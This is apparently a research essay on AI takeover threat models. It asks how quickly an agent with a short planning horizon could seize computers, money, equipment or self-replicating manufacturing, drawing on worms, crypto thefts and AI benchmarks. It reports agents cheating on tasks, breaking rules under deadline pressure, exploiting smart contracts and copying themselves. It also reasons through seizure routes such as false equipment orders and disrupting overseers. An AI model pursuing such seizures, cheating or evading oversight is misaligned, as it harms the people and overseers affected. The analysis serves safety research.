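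Longer tasks may give agents more opportunity to cheat. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) covers programming tasks that take agents hours. Agents attempted to cheat on 15 of the 20 audited tasks, and several attempts took more than 30 steps, though none earned any reward. The attempts used 5% to 45% as many tokens (the word fragments a model processes) as honest work on the same task. A tight token limit could give agents more reason to cheat, but also less time to find a way.

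### Experiments that add deadlines

Other researchers have put agents under time pressure. A deadline in an agent's instructions is different from a short planning horizon. An agent that has to finish by Friday may still care about what happens on Saturday. These experiments can show whether urgency leads to rule-breaking, but not whether agents disregard later consequences.

In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated an online market for second-hand goods in which 100 AI agents traded for 30 days. They then copied the market and ran each copy for seven more days, with one of five models controlling the same 20 agents. These agents had ordinary instructions in some copies, while in others they also had to complete at least three sales within five days and two purchases within three days.

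With the deadlines, attempts to promise one item to several buyers rose from 71 to 107, and every model made more of them. But the agents also traded more, making 1,921 deals instead of 1,457, so the rate rose only from about 4.9 to 5.6 attempts per 100 deals. The added instructions included sales targets as well as deadlines, and either could have caused the increase.

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) suggests that an agent's targets may make it reckless. In one simulated business, a cost target fell in steps to 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum wage of 2,320 yuan. Five of the eight models then paid an illegal wage. In another version, where the target never fell below the minimum wage, all the models obeyed the law. The two versions differed only in the target, so a shorter deadline cannot explain the violations.

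*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models, which on average chose a forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios without pressure and 46.9% with it. Time was only one of six kinds of pressure, which also included financial losses and threats to the agent's survival. The permitted tool always failed, so an agent could finish the task only by breaking the rules.

A deadline can also lead an agent to break rules when it leaves no permitted way to succeed. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) gave an agent a rule against air travel and a client who urgently needed to reach Tokyo by 9:00. The fastest train would have arrived five hours late, and the agent decided to book a flight as an exception. Without the urgent wording, it told the client that no permitted route was available. Across all the tests, high pressure reduced the share of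 rules that GPT-4o followed from 71% to 55%, while its success rate rose from 61% to 69%.

However, Jiang and Tang also found that agents followed fewer rules when runs grew from the usual 10 to 20 steps to more than 50, even without added urgency. Agents may be more tempted to break a rule when they have to finish quickly, but they may also lose track of it over a long run.

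## How much could be taken through computers and markets within hours

Seizure time should be lowest for things that exist as records in computers, such as bank balances, passwords and control of machines, because nothing physical has to move. Human attackers have taken such things within minutes, but they have often needed much longer to use them, and that time also counts towards seizure time.

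### Seventy-five thousand machines in ten minutes

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. The Slammer worm began spreading at about 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003 among machines running Microsoft database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. Within 10 minutes the worm had infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines, at least 75,000 in all.

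A doubling time of 8.5 seconds is a growth time of about 12 seconds. By the growth model's rule, even an agent with a one-minute horizon would have reason to spread at that rate for the first 48 seconds, multiplying its machines by about 49, and then use them for the remaining 12 seconds.

If Slammer had kept up its early pace, it would have spread from one machine to 90% of its targets in under three minutes, even allowing for the copies that landed on machines already infected. But its own traffic slowed it down, as Route Fifty's *Sapphire signals a new type of threat, experts say* (2003) explains. According to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, its scanning peaked after about three minutes, at over 55 million internet addresses a second. An earlier worm, Code Red, infected nearly 360,000 machines, but took 12 hours to infect most of them.

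People did not slow Slammer down. Paxson, Savage and colleagues concluded that it spread too quickly for any human response to work.

The Slammer worm did nothing except spread, so its author gained no use of the infected machines. It still disrupted banks, transport and government offices. Disruption alone can help an agent that wants its overseers out of contact until its deadline, T, and causing it takes less time than putting 75,000 unfamiliar servers to work.

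### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A more recent scare involved PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several PHP bugs in 2024, which went unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 another team, with some help from AI, turned them into working attacks. The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, released fixes on 21 October.

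Attackers tried to exploit the flaws immediately. By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). A day later, dozens of experts gave the same assessment in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026), explaining that most of the published attacks worked only in ideal laboratory conditions.

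SC Media UK reported in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* that exploitation was still not widespread on the afternoon of 26 October. By that morning, one laboratory's monitoring systems had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. A researcher had also recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoy servers, though his setup made the attack easier.

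The first serious losses became known two days later. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls, with targets in four countries, and breached a network linked to the US government. On 30 October, Whittaker judged that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. A more alarming headline in Ferreira (2026), *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, described the exploit as "ravaging" servers by 4 November.

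PHP runs on far more machines than the software Slammer attacked, yet attackers took much less in the first week. Slammer worked in much the same way on every vulnerable machine, but a PHP attack that succeeded on one server often failed on another. Differences among computers therefore slow seizure, even when the computers share a flaw.

However, most of these attackers learned of the flaws when website owners did, so they were racing against people who were already installing the fixes. An agent that discovered a flaw by itself would not face that race. Attacks may also become more reliable. The chief executive of Trail of Bits, a security company, described the company's unreleased version of the attack as "production-grade", meaning that it worked on ordinary servers under normal load.

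### A day's wait and then a single transaction

Financial thefts can be faster still, because one ledger entry can move any sum. In April 2022 an attacker emptied Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project governed by its users' votes. Each user's number of votes depended on how much they had deposited.

CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* describes how the attacker submitted a proposal to transfer the project's funds, waited the required 24 hours, and then took out a flash loan, which is borrowed and repaid within a single transaction. The attacker deposited at least $350 million of the borrowed money. This gave the attacker 79% of the votes, according to Halborn, another security firm, more than the two-thirds needed to pass the proposal. The proposal passed, the funds were transferred, and the attacker repaid the loan. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept $76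 million.

Taking control of the project took one transaction, but the whole plan took a day. The waiting period was supposed to give people time to notice a bad proposal, and it failed at that. For an agent with a ten-hour horizon, though, the same wait would have made the theft pointless. A built-in delay longer than the agent's horizon has this effect whether or not anyone is watching.

The delay stops such an agent only if the agent has to wait through all of it. If somebody else had submitted a suitable proposal 23 hours earlier, an agent with a two-hour horizon could have done the rest. A series of short-lived agents could do the same by accident if one left a half-finished transaction in its files and the next found it.

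### Bank orders and stolen coins

In February 2016, thieves sent orders to move $951 million out of the Bangladesh central bank's account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The New York Fed paid out $101 million and stopped the rest. A bank handling a $20 million payment to Sri Lanka queried a misspelt name, and that money was returned. The thieves got the remaining $81 million (MPR News, *Feds charge North Korean cyber-operative in Sony hack, ransomware attack*, 2018). That was about 8.5% of what they had tried to take.

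In *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*, the US Justice Department blamed a North Korean hacking team for the theft. Sending the orders took hours, but the team had spent months preparing, and its helpers had opened accounts in the Philippines to receive the money. A faster hacker could break in more quickly but would still have to wait for a bank to open an account.

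The thieves also gained time by sending the orders just before the weekend in Bangladesh, which was followed by a public holiday in the Philippines. By the time Philippine banks acted on requests to stop the payments, most of the money had gone to casinos.

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025 was much larger and did not go through a bank. Hackers took about $1.5 billion within minutes. Five days later, the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Reuters' *FBI says North Korea was responsible for $1.5 billion ByBit hack* (2025), the FBI said the thieves had converted "some of the stolen assets" into bitcoin and other virtual assets spread across thousands of addresses. The FBI expected them to exchange these for ordinary money eventually.

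NK News' *US confirms North Korea behind record-breaking $1.5B crypto heist from Bybit* (2025) reports that the FBI published a list of addresses and asked the industry to block transactions linked to them. A patient thief can wait years for attention to fade, but an agent with a one-day horizon would have had to spend the $1.5 billion while the industry was looking for it.

### What AI agents find in financial contracts

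People carried out all of these thefts. Anthropic helped build SCONE-bench, which uses smart contracts to measure what AI agents could do. Smart contracts are programs that hold money on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers, and pay it out according to fixed rules. A flaw in the rules can let a stranger withdraw other people's money, as happened in November 2025 when an attacker took more than $120 million from a trading application called Balancer. The agents work on a private copy of the blockchain, so they steal no real money, and their score is the value of what they would have taken.

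The test contains 405 contracts that thieves robbed between 2020 and 2025. CryptoRank reports that each agent had one hour per contract to find the flaw and exploit it. Together, ten models exploited 207 of the contracts, for a total of $550.1 million in simulated theft.

Some of the models may have read about the older thefts during training, so the researchers looked separately at 34 contracts that thieves robbed after March 2025, too late for the models to have learned about them. CyberInsider reports that Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together succeeded on 19 of these, for a simulated $4.6 million.

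An agent looking for money in the real world would not know in advance which contracts had flaws. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows leading AI models racking up millions* describes an experiment closer to that situation, in which agents examined 2,849 new contracts with no known flaws and found two new flaws. GPT-5 took $3,694 in simulation and cost about $3,476 to run, for a profit of 6%.

| Contracts | Number attacked | Number exploited | Simulated takings |
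|---|---|---|---|
| Already robbed, 2020 to 2025 | 405 | 207 | $550.1 million |
| Already robbed, after March 2025 | 34 | 19 | $4.6 million |
| New, no known flaw | 2,849 | 2 | $3,694 |

The bottom row best indicates what an agent of 2025 could have expected to make from an ordinary afternoon's search. The figure is low, but it comes from models that are now a year old, and the profit would rise quickly if models became cheaper or found more flaws. The search is also easy to divide among copies of an agent. At an hour per contract, one agent would need almost four months to examine all 2,849 contracts, while 2,849 copies would need an hour.

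The simulation leaves out most of what happens after a theft. In it, nobody freezes the money, no other thief takes it first, and selling the stolen assets does not lower their price.

### Break-ins at machine speed

By autumn 2026, criminals and governments were using AI agents for real intrusions. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agents worked faster than human attackers, searched more thoroughly and cost little. In minutes, they could find a forgotten password or an unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

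The FBI (2026), in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks*, describes largely automated campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments and police forces. (A presidential order requires US agencies to call AI "super intelligence", according to Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.) AI agents handled several stages of the intrusions, from exploring a network to copying its data. Skinner adds that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has responded to "numerous" attacks of this kind.

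Neither agency gives a typical time from first contact to control, so the reports establish that seizure time is falling but not by how much. The tools they describe are also used by people, who still choose the targets and supervise the attacks (ThreatRoundup, *FBI*, 2026).

The NCSC stresses that the agents exploit familiar weaknesses and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. This is encouraging for well-run organisations, but an agent that wants more computers does not need particular ones and can search for those with careless owners. The NCSC also finds the present tools noisy and easy to detect, though this deters an agent only if somebody will react before T.

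AI systems may soon be able to break into well-defended targets as well as weak ones. On 1 December 2026 the NCSC described a "significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the institute had not planted any flaws in the test network. The NCSC advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install security fixes within hours.

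The FBI, sharing this concern about speed, recommends that systems automatically cancel stolen passwords and cut off affected machines, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards. It also recommends replacing permanent machine passwords with ones that soon expire, so that an agent that steals one has only a short time to use it.

### How fast an agent could copy itself

For many goals, the most useful thing to seize is computing power to run more copies of the agent. Researchers at Fudan University reported in December 2024 that two AI models, when told to copy themselves and given the tools, got a second copy running on machines the researchers supplied in 50% and 90% of trials. In April 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute tested the skills an agent would need to spread further. The best models could rent computers and copy model files out of weakly protected systems, but they struggled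 to pass cloud companies' identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

Both tests are old for this field, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had better hacking skills than either group of models. Some obstacles, such as the size of a model's files, have less to do with skill. Slammer was 376 bytes long and fit in a single internet packet. The files of a large AI model can take up a terabyte, nearly three billion times as much.

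Sending a terabyte over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes 2 hours 13 minutes. If every copy could make one more in that time, the growth time (the time to multiply by e, or about 2.7) would be about 3.2 hours. An agent with a four-hour horizon would have little reason to copy itself, since the best plan would increase its numbers by less than a third. With a one-day horizon, the best plan would increase them about 650-fold. If the connection were ten times faster, even the four-hour agent would in theory have reason to grow nearly 100,000-fold.

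The agent would run out of suitable machines long before then. Each copy of such a model needs about a terabyte of fast memory attached to specialised chips. Web servers and office computers lack this, so an agent could infect all 75,000 machines that the Slammer worm reached and be unable to run on any of them. Most of the machines that could run it are in data centres, whose owners notice when expensive chips stop doing paid work.

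The agent could avoid copying its files by starting extra sessions of a model that a company already runs. The NCSC says attackers' costs have fallen partly because of cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. Buying access takes minutes, but the company that runs the model can still limit each account's use and close accounts with unusual activity, so its monitoring is one of the more important checks on a fast seizure.

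### Turning loot into something useful

Suppose a thief holds tokens with a listed value of $100 million and wants dollars. The only market is an automated pool that contains $10 million and tokens of the same value. A common type of pool sets its prices so that the amount of dollars in it multiplied by the amount of tokens stays constant. Ignoring fees, a seller who brings tokens with a listed value of x million dollars then receives

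10x/(10 + x) million dollars

Selling everything at once brings in $9.1 million. The pool cannot pay out more than the $10 million it contains, however many tokens the thief has stolen.

A thief who sells the tokens more slowly receives more for them. If other traders restore the pool every hour, selling a tenth of the tokens each hour for ten hours brings in $50 million, and selling a hundredth each hour for a hundred hours brings in $91 million. This assumes that nobody freezes the tokens during the sale and that news of the theft doesn't lower their price. A short horizon therefore reduces the proceeds of a theft, in addition to ruling out thefts that take longer.

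Some steps in ordinary finance are slower. Most trades in US shares settle one business day after the trade, so an agent that sold stolen shares on a Friday would normally have to wait until Monday for the money. Banks can also reverse some payments. A reversal after T does not matter to the agent, but a cloud company that fears losing the money may wait for the payment to clear before it supplies any computers, which would use up some of the agent's time before its deadline.

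These brakes work best against large sums. Suppose an agent costs $10 an hour to run and has four hours to translate as many pages as it can. It spends one hour stealing assets worth $1,000 and another selling them and renting machines. The money then pays for 50 extra copies for the remaining two hours, which adds 100 hours of work. If the theft has an even chance of success and failure means no pages, the agent can expect about 50 hours of work, compared with four if it stays honest. Thin markets wouldn't prevent a $1,000 sale. But the cloud company could stop the agent by checking new customers' identities or limiting how much they can rent on their first day, since the agent has allowed only an hour to sell the assets and rent the machines.

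An agent could also sell stolen coins at a discount to someone with more time. A criminal group willing to wait five years might pay 10% of the listed value, so $1.5 billion in coins would bring in $150 million immediately. The agent would have to find the buyer before T, and the buyer would have to trust that the coins were worth having.

An AI system can achieve some goals by holding resources without spending them. If a company rewards a trading agent for its account balance at 5 p.m., money that arrives at 4:59 counts in full, even if a bank reverses the transfer the next morning. Designers can avoid this by rewarding only settled money, but the agent then has to care about its results until settlement, which lengthens its planning horizon.

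Delays are among the few limits that people can set deliberately. If large transfers, new accounts and increases in computing power all took at least a day, an agent with a ten-hour horizon could gain little by seeking them. In a similar recommendation, the FBI says that AI tools that read emails or invoices from outside an organisation must not start payments without a person's approval. But delays would also make honest customers wait, and an agent could still use any channel that had no delay. The Beanstalk attacker waited a day for the proposal but borrowed hundreds of millions of dollars immediately.

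### Seizure times set against four horizons

The table shows how far each seizure would have got within a minute, an hour, a day and a week. Times for the thefts from Bangladesh Bank and Bybit start at the first transfer order and exclude preparation. Times for Beanstalk start at the proposal, and those for PHP at the release of the fixes. The entries for AI agents are estimates based on the tests and calculations above, for an agent that has already found its target or a suitable machine.

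| Seizure | One minute | One hour | One day | One week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading a worm (Slammer) | About 130 machines infected | Over 90% of vulnerable machines infected, services disrupted | No further gain | No further gain |
| Attacking PHP sites after the fixes came out | Nothing | Nothing confirmed | Millions of attempts, no confirmed break-in | 24 firewalls compromised |
| Buying a vote (Beanstalk) | Nothing | Nothing | Vote possible only as the day ends | $76 million held |
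| Sending false bank orders (Bangladesh Bank) | Nothing | Orders under way | Money in the thieves' accounts | Most of $81 million moved on to casinos |
| Robbing an exchange (Bybit) | Transfer under way | $1.5 billion held | Mostly unspent | Some exchanged for other cryptocurrencies |
| AI agent robbing a flawed contract | Nothing | Money held | Small sums spent, large ones sold at a discount | Larger sums sold at better prices |
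| AI agent copying a one-terabyte model at one gigabit a second | Nothing | Copy incomplete | Hundreds of copies, if suitable machines are available | As many copies as there are suitable machines |

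## How much of the physical world could be taken within hours or days

Physical things are usually slower to take than bank balances, because somebody has to move, operate or make them. An agent might commandeer many existing resources in an afternoon, such as data centres, power grids, vehicles and the labour of people it pays or deceives. It can also build new capacity, such as factories, power stations and robots, but no industry that exists today could build much for it within a week.

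### Commandeering what exists

Suppose an agent runs a town's flood defences, and its goal is to stack as many sandbags as possible before the river peaks in 24 hours. It has ten machines that each stack 60 bags an hour, so they can stack 14,400 bags in that time. It could also send false orders to 90 similar machines on building sites in the region. If the agent needs two hours to arrange the orders and the machines take two more to arrive, the total rises to about 122,000 bags. Ordering new machines from a factory would add nothing, because they would arrive weeks after the flood.

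Travel time limits this kind of seizure, however clever the agent is. A lorry that averages 80 kilometres an hour covers 160 kilometres in two hours and about 1,900 in a day. If machines are spread evenly across a region, the number within reach grows with the square of the travel time, so doubling the time quadruples the number, which is far slower growth than that of a computer worm.

Grace gives a reason to expect an agent in a hurry to commandeer what others have made. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average modern American who can get drinks from overseas. Bob's power comes mostly from access to what other people have made. Someone twice as clever as everyone else gets a larger share of the same technology, not technology that is twice as good. Grace adds that the size of this share depends on whether society employs,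 pays and listens to someone, and people may refuse to do any of this for AI systems.

An agent whose goal ends tonight could promise a thousand workers double wages next Friday and would have no reason to pay them. Hiring platforms can prevent this by collecting the full payment before work starts, although the agent could still pay with stolen money.

Controlling a computer does not always mean controlling the equipment attached to it. In December 2015, hackers who had broken into three Ukrainian electricity distributors opened circuit breakers remotely and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff restored power within hours by operating equipment manually. The hackers could switch off part of the grid, but they could not keep control of it or use its electricity. People on site can likewise unplug a hijacked data centre, but this protects them only if they act before the agent's deadline.

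Robots would weaken this defence, because an agent that controlled them would no longer need people to do physical work. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that the economy has few autonomous robots today, but expects production to reach tens of millions of units within a few years of AGI. If many of them ran the same software, an agent that found one flaw in it could take them over in an hour. A mixture of makes and software would slow the agent down, as differences among web servers slowed the PHP attacks.

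### How fast industry could multiply

Building new resources takes much longer than seizing existing ones. An agent has reason to multiply its resources only if its deadline is more than about 1.44 doubling times away. Physical output currently takes decades to double, partly because people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces and extra factories would be of little use without workers to staff them.

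Binder estimates how fast an economy could grow if robots and AI did all the work. He uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium and the aluminium that goes into aircraft. He adds how much equipment each industry uses and how quickly it wears out, then calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself if it reinvested all its output. He finds that output could double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. He assumes 2017 production methods and no new inventions.

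An economy that doubles yearly has a growth time (the time it takes to grow by a factor of e) of about 17 months. It grows by 1.3% in a week, so an agent with a one-week horizon has no reason to expand it. Expansion would be worthwhile within a week only if industry could double in less than five days. Under the same model, an agent with a five-year horizon would let the economy grow nearly twelvefold before turning to its goal.

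Binder's yearly rate also applies to an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry and robots. Starting from today's economy, he expects electricity supply to take about four years to double and another two to double again. Denain and Rivière similarly point out in *How fast could robot production scale up?* that software can be copied almost instantly, but every robot needs physical components, a factory and workers to assemble it.

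The factories are slow to build too. In *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, Binder cites Tesla's Shanghai plant, built in 168 days, as an example of current best practice. Most factories take one to two years. He thinks robot crews working around the clock might finish a factory in three to six months.

Even a single robot can take weeks to pay for itself. If it costs $30,000 and replaces a worker who earns $30 an hour, it has to work for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks around the clock, to recover its cost. An agent with a one-week horizon would do better to rent or steal a robot than to buy one.

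One reader of Binder's analysis finds it plausible that chip production would be the main bottleneck, because the sector is complex and has long lead times, but thinks this is unlikely to prevent fairly fast growth. Binder replies that chips make up a small part of the capital such an economy needs, so it could build extra capacity in advance. Vasco Grilo, who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), comments that the analysis shows such growth is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is. If growth is slower than Binder estimates, building is even less attractive to an agent with a short horizon.

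### Microbes as evidence of faster growth

Other forecasts allow for much faster growth. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a Forethought paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that robot-run industry could double every few years or even months with present kinds of manufacturing. They think the doubling time could fall to days or weeks at peak growth, since living things already copy themselves that quickly, but they do not claim to know.

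Many common bacteria double in about 20 minutes under good conditions. *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (2025) uses theory and measurement to put the fastest possible doubling time for a bacterial cell at about 500 seconds, while bacteria in extreme environments take almost 100 million times as long. A replicator's speed therefore depends heavily on its surroundings as well as its design.

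Engineered replicators might be faster than these figures. The physicist Jeremy England modelled the replication of *E. coli* and found that bacteria could grow much faster without breaking the second law of thermodynamics (Trafton 2013, *How quickly can a bacterium grow?*). A reader commenting on *The industrial explosion* objects to treating biological doubling times as a limit, since evolution had no particular reason to find the fastest design.

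| What multiplies | Doubling time | Shortest horizon at which multiplying it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Industry today | Decades | Decades |
| Electricity supply just after full automation (Binder) | About 4 years | About 6 years |
| Robot-run industry (Binder) | About 1 year | About 17 months |
| Robot-run industry at its possible peak (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | Days or weeks | A day and a half, if it doubles daily |
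| Common bacteria in good conditions | About 20 minutes | About 29 minutes |

The last column does not show how much an agent would end up with. With one bacterium and one hour, the best plan leaves it with about three bacteria. Growing a single *E. coli* cell into a tonne of cells takes 61 doublings, or about 20 hours, and needs tonnes of food and a good cooling system. A tonne of bacteria would help with most goals only if somebody had worked out how to make bacteria produce computers, fuel or something else the agent can use.

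### Machines that eat the biosphere

In the most extreme proposal for fast building, often called "grey goo", a microscopic machine turns living matter into copies of itself until no living matter is left. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators*, calculated how quickly this could happen. Nobody has built such a machine, and Freitas thinks building one would almost certainly require long, deliberate effort.

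He estimates a growth time of about 100 seconds. The first machine would weigh 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms, and the carbon in the biosphere would be enough for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of machines. If nothing else slowed them down, the time t in seconds would follow from

1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ × e^(t/100) = 1.2 × 10¹⁵

which gives t ≈ 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours. The machines would also have to spread. Carried by the wind from one place, they would need about a month to cover the Earth. From 10,000 evenly spaced places they would need about six hours, but somebody would first have to deliver them there.

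Heat is a much tighter limit. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of machines releases about 100 megajoules (MJ) of heat. The Earth can shed that heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more only if its surface gets hotter. The machines therefore have to slow down or heat the planet. The table gives Freitas's minimum times for the last doubling, in which the machines convert the second half of the biosphere.

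| Average surface temperature | If building releases 0.1 MJ per kilogram | If building releases 100 MJ per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 12°C (about 4°C of warming in Freitas's model) | 14 hours | 19 months |
| 27°C | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 100°C | 17 minutes | 12 days |

At 100 MJ per kilogram, the machines could not finish within a week even if they heated the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. Freitas's main estimate is about 20 months, with around 4°C of warming. He argues that this would give people time to detect the machines and respond.

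The left-hand column comes from a theoretical estimate of how little energy such machines might waste, and Freitas knew of no design that could achieve it. Plants and other carbon-fixing organisms use about 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, by Freitas and Ralph Merkle, gives roughly 4,000 to 15,000 MJ per kilogram for their own first design. By Freitas's formula, the last doubling at 100°C would then take about 14 months to five years.

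An agent that wanted only a few tonnes of machines could have them before the whole biosphere was consumed. With a growth time of 100 seconds and an average temperature of 27°C, the global heat limit starts to slow the machines' growth only when their total mass reaches about 50 million tonnes. In theory, one machine could multiply to that mass in under two hours.

But those 50 million tonnes would be spread over the whole planet, at about a tenth of a gram per square metre. A single tonne of machines multiplying at full speed would give off a gigawatt of heat, about the output of a large power station. To stay at 27°C without special cooling, it would have to spread over about ten square kilometres. Heat would therefore slow a concentrated seizure long before it threatened the biosphere, but would not stop an agent that needed only a few kilograms.

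### What takes six hours in "Eternity in six hours"

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a well-known paper, appears to describe a far larger seizure in a single afternoon. It argues that a civilisation like ours could start colonising every galaxy it can reach. Armstrong and Sandberg were trying to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no sign of aliens if intelligent life is common, not to forecast what an AI system might do.

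Armstrong and Sandberg imagine a Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, that turns a third of the Sun's output into usable power. Six hours is how long the swarm would take to supply the energy to launch about 1.5 billion fusion-powered probes at 80% of the speed of light, two for each galaxy within reach. Each probe would weigh 15 tonnes and carry a 30-gram machine able to copy itself from local materials. If that machine weighed 500 tonnes, as in an older and more cautious design, the launch would need 11,400 years of the swarm's power.

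The solar collectors that would power the probes' launch have to be built first. Armstrong and Sandberg propose making them from the planet Mercury, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface. The panels power equipment that throws rock into space, where other machines turn it into collectors, which send power back to speed up the digging. This takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of the planet is taken apart in the last four years. They assume that turning a load of rock into working collectors takes five years, so an agent would see no return from the project before then. The probes would take far longer, up to billions of years, to reach their targets.

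Even 31 years may be too fast. *Against Planet-Eating Nanoreplicators* considers tiny machines that take Mercury apart using only the sunlight falling on it, about 9,000 watts per square metre. Breaking a kilogram of rock into its elements takes about 10 MJ, and a cubic metre of rock weighs about 3,000 kilograms, so even perfectly efficient machines would need 39 days to get through a metre of rock, or about 2.6 centimetres a day. The paper concludes that building a Dyson swarm this way would take centuries at least and more likely many millennia.

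Armstrong and Sandberg estimate a much shorter time because their collectors gather sunlight from a far larger area and beam it to Mercury. This creates a heat problem, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how to cool the planet's core during the work. On either estimate, the project would take too long to be useful to an agent with a one-week horizon.

### Whether an AI system could invent faster manufacturing

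These growth times would not protect people for long if an AI system could quickly invent something better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, has long argued that a superintelligence could do so using biology. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the ribosome as its main example. Ribosomes assemble a cell's proteins, which can in turn make other materials, such as bone. A clever enough system might use ribosomes in ways people have not thought of, or to build better ribosomes. Yudkowsky also points to algae, which are in effect microscopic solar-powered factories that copy themselves.

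Bostrom's *Superintelligence* retells a scenario from Yudkowsky in which an AI system designs proteins, orders them from commercial laboratories and gets an unsuspecting person to combine them into a primitive machine that can build better ones. When Yudkowsky first described this, he noted that some laboratories promised results within 72 hours. Even this fast route would be too slow for an agent with a one-day horizon, unless the materials had already arrived.

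Grace argues that people who expect a somewhat superhuman system to produce new superweapons by itself are confusing what one mind can do with what a whole society can do. Her main counterexample is the Manhattan Project, which took about 100,000 people several years even though one of them was John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for his intelligence. She also describes a future in which many tasks leave little room to improve on what people already do. After a brief golden age, science in that future moves very fast only in fields where thinking was the main bottleneck, which leaves out medicine. But she does not predict this future, and guesses that there is a lot of room for improvement.

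Grace accepts that the Manhattan Project example does not rule out rapid progress by a large group of AI systems. Suppose the project took 300,000 person-years. If all of that work were thinking, about 16 million copies of an AI system, each as productive as one person, could do it in a week. But many of the project's 100,000 workers built and ran the plants that produced uranium and plutonium, and more thinking would not have sped up physical steps such as waiting for concrete to set.

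*Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that most of what an AI system would have to learn to build nanomachines is specific to them, so it could not learn it from unrelated experiments or disguise the work as something else for long. The paper says an AI system might eventually succeed, but that people have a good chance of delaying it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AIs doing research could get far more from each experiment. They could reuse old data, replace some tests with simulations and put the equivalent of millions of years of human thought into choosing the most informative tests. They could also run many tests at once, though this would help least when each test depends on earlier results. If a design needs 20 successive rounds of testing and each round takes a day, the testing takes 20 days no matter how many copies of the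 agent work on it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast is less dramatic than Yudkowsky's. They think AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in a decade, or possibly much more. They calculate that at ten times the historical speed, the Manhattan Project would still have taken about three months from its launch to the bombing of Hiroshima. At that speed, a one-week horizon would allow about as much progress as ten weeks does now.

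### Physical limits and guesses about research

Some premises in these arguments are physical limits that no amount of intelligence can change. Every conversion of energy produces waste heat, the starting point of *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024), and a planet has to get hotter to radiate more of it. Making a material from its natural ingredients takes a minimum amount of energy, though *The AI industrial explosion part 4* shows that present industry uses more. Mercury receives a fixed amount of sunlight per square metre.

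We can only guess how close future machines could come to these limits. In Freitas's calculation, the law of radiation is certain, but the last doubling at 100°C takes between 17 minutes and five years, depending on how much energy the machines waste. We can also only guess how long it would take to invent such machines, and the Manhattan Project, ribosomes and algae are indirect evidence. Factory construction times are less certain than the law of radiation but more certain than these guesses, because people have measured them but could probably shorten them.

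The time needed to invent a fast replicator protects people only until someone invents one. An agent with a one-day horizon has no reason to spend five years on that research, but companies and governments do, because they plan that far ahead. Once someone has a working design and the equipment to build it, an agent could steal both and would then need only enough time to use them.

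## Whether the horizon is counted in clock time, thinking time or actions

A designer who wants an agent to look only one day ahead has to specify how that day is measured. It could be 24 hours of clock time or 24 hours of thinking time, which depends on how much reasoning the agent has done. The designer could also ignore both and count the agent's actions. An agent that thinks 50 times as fast as a person gets 50 hours of thinking time in one hour of clock time, but a lorry it directs still covers only about 80 kilometres in that hour.

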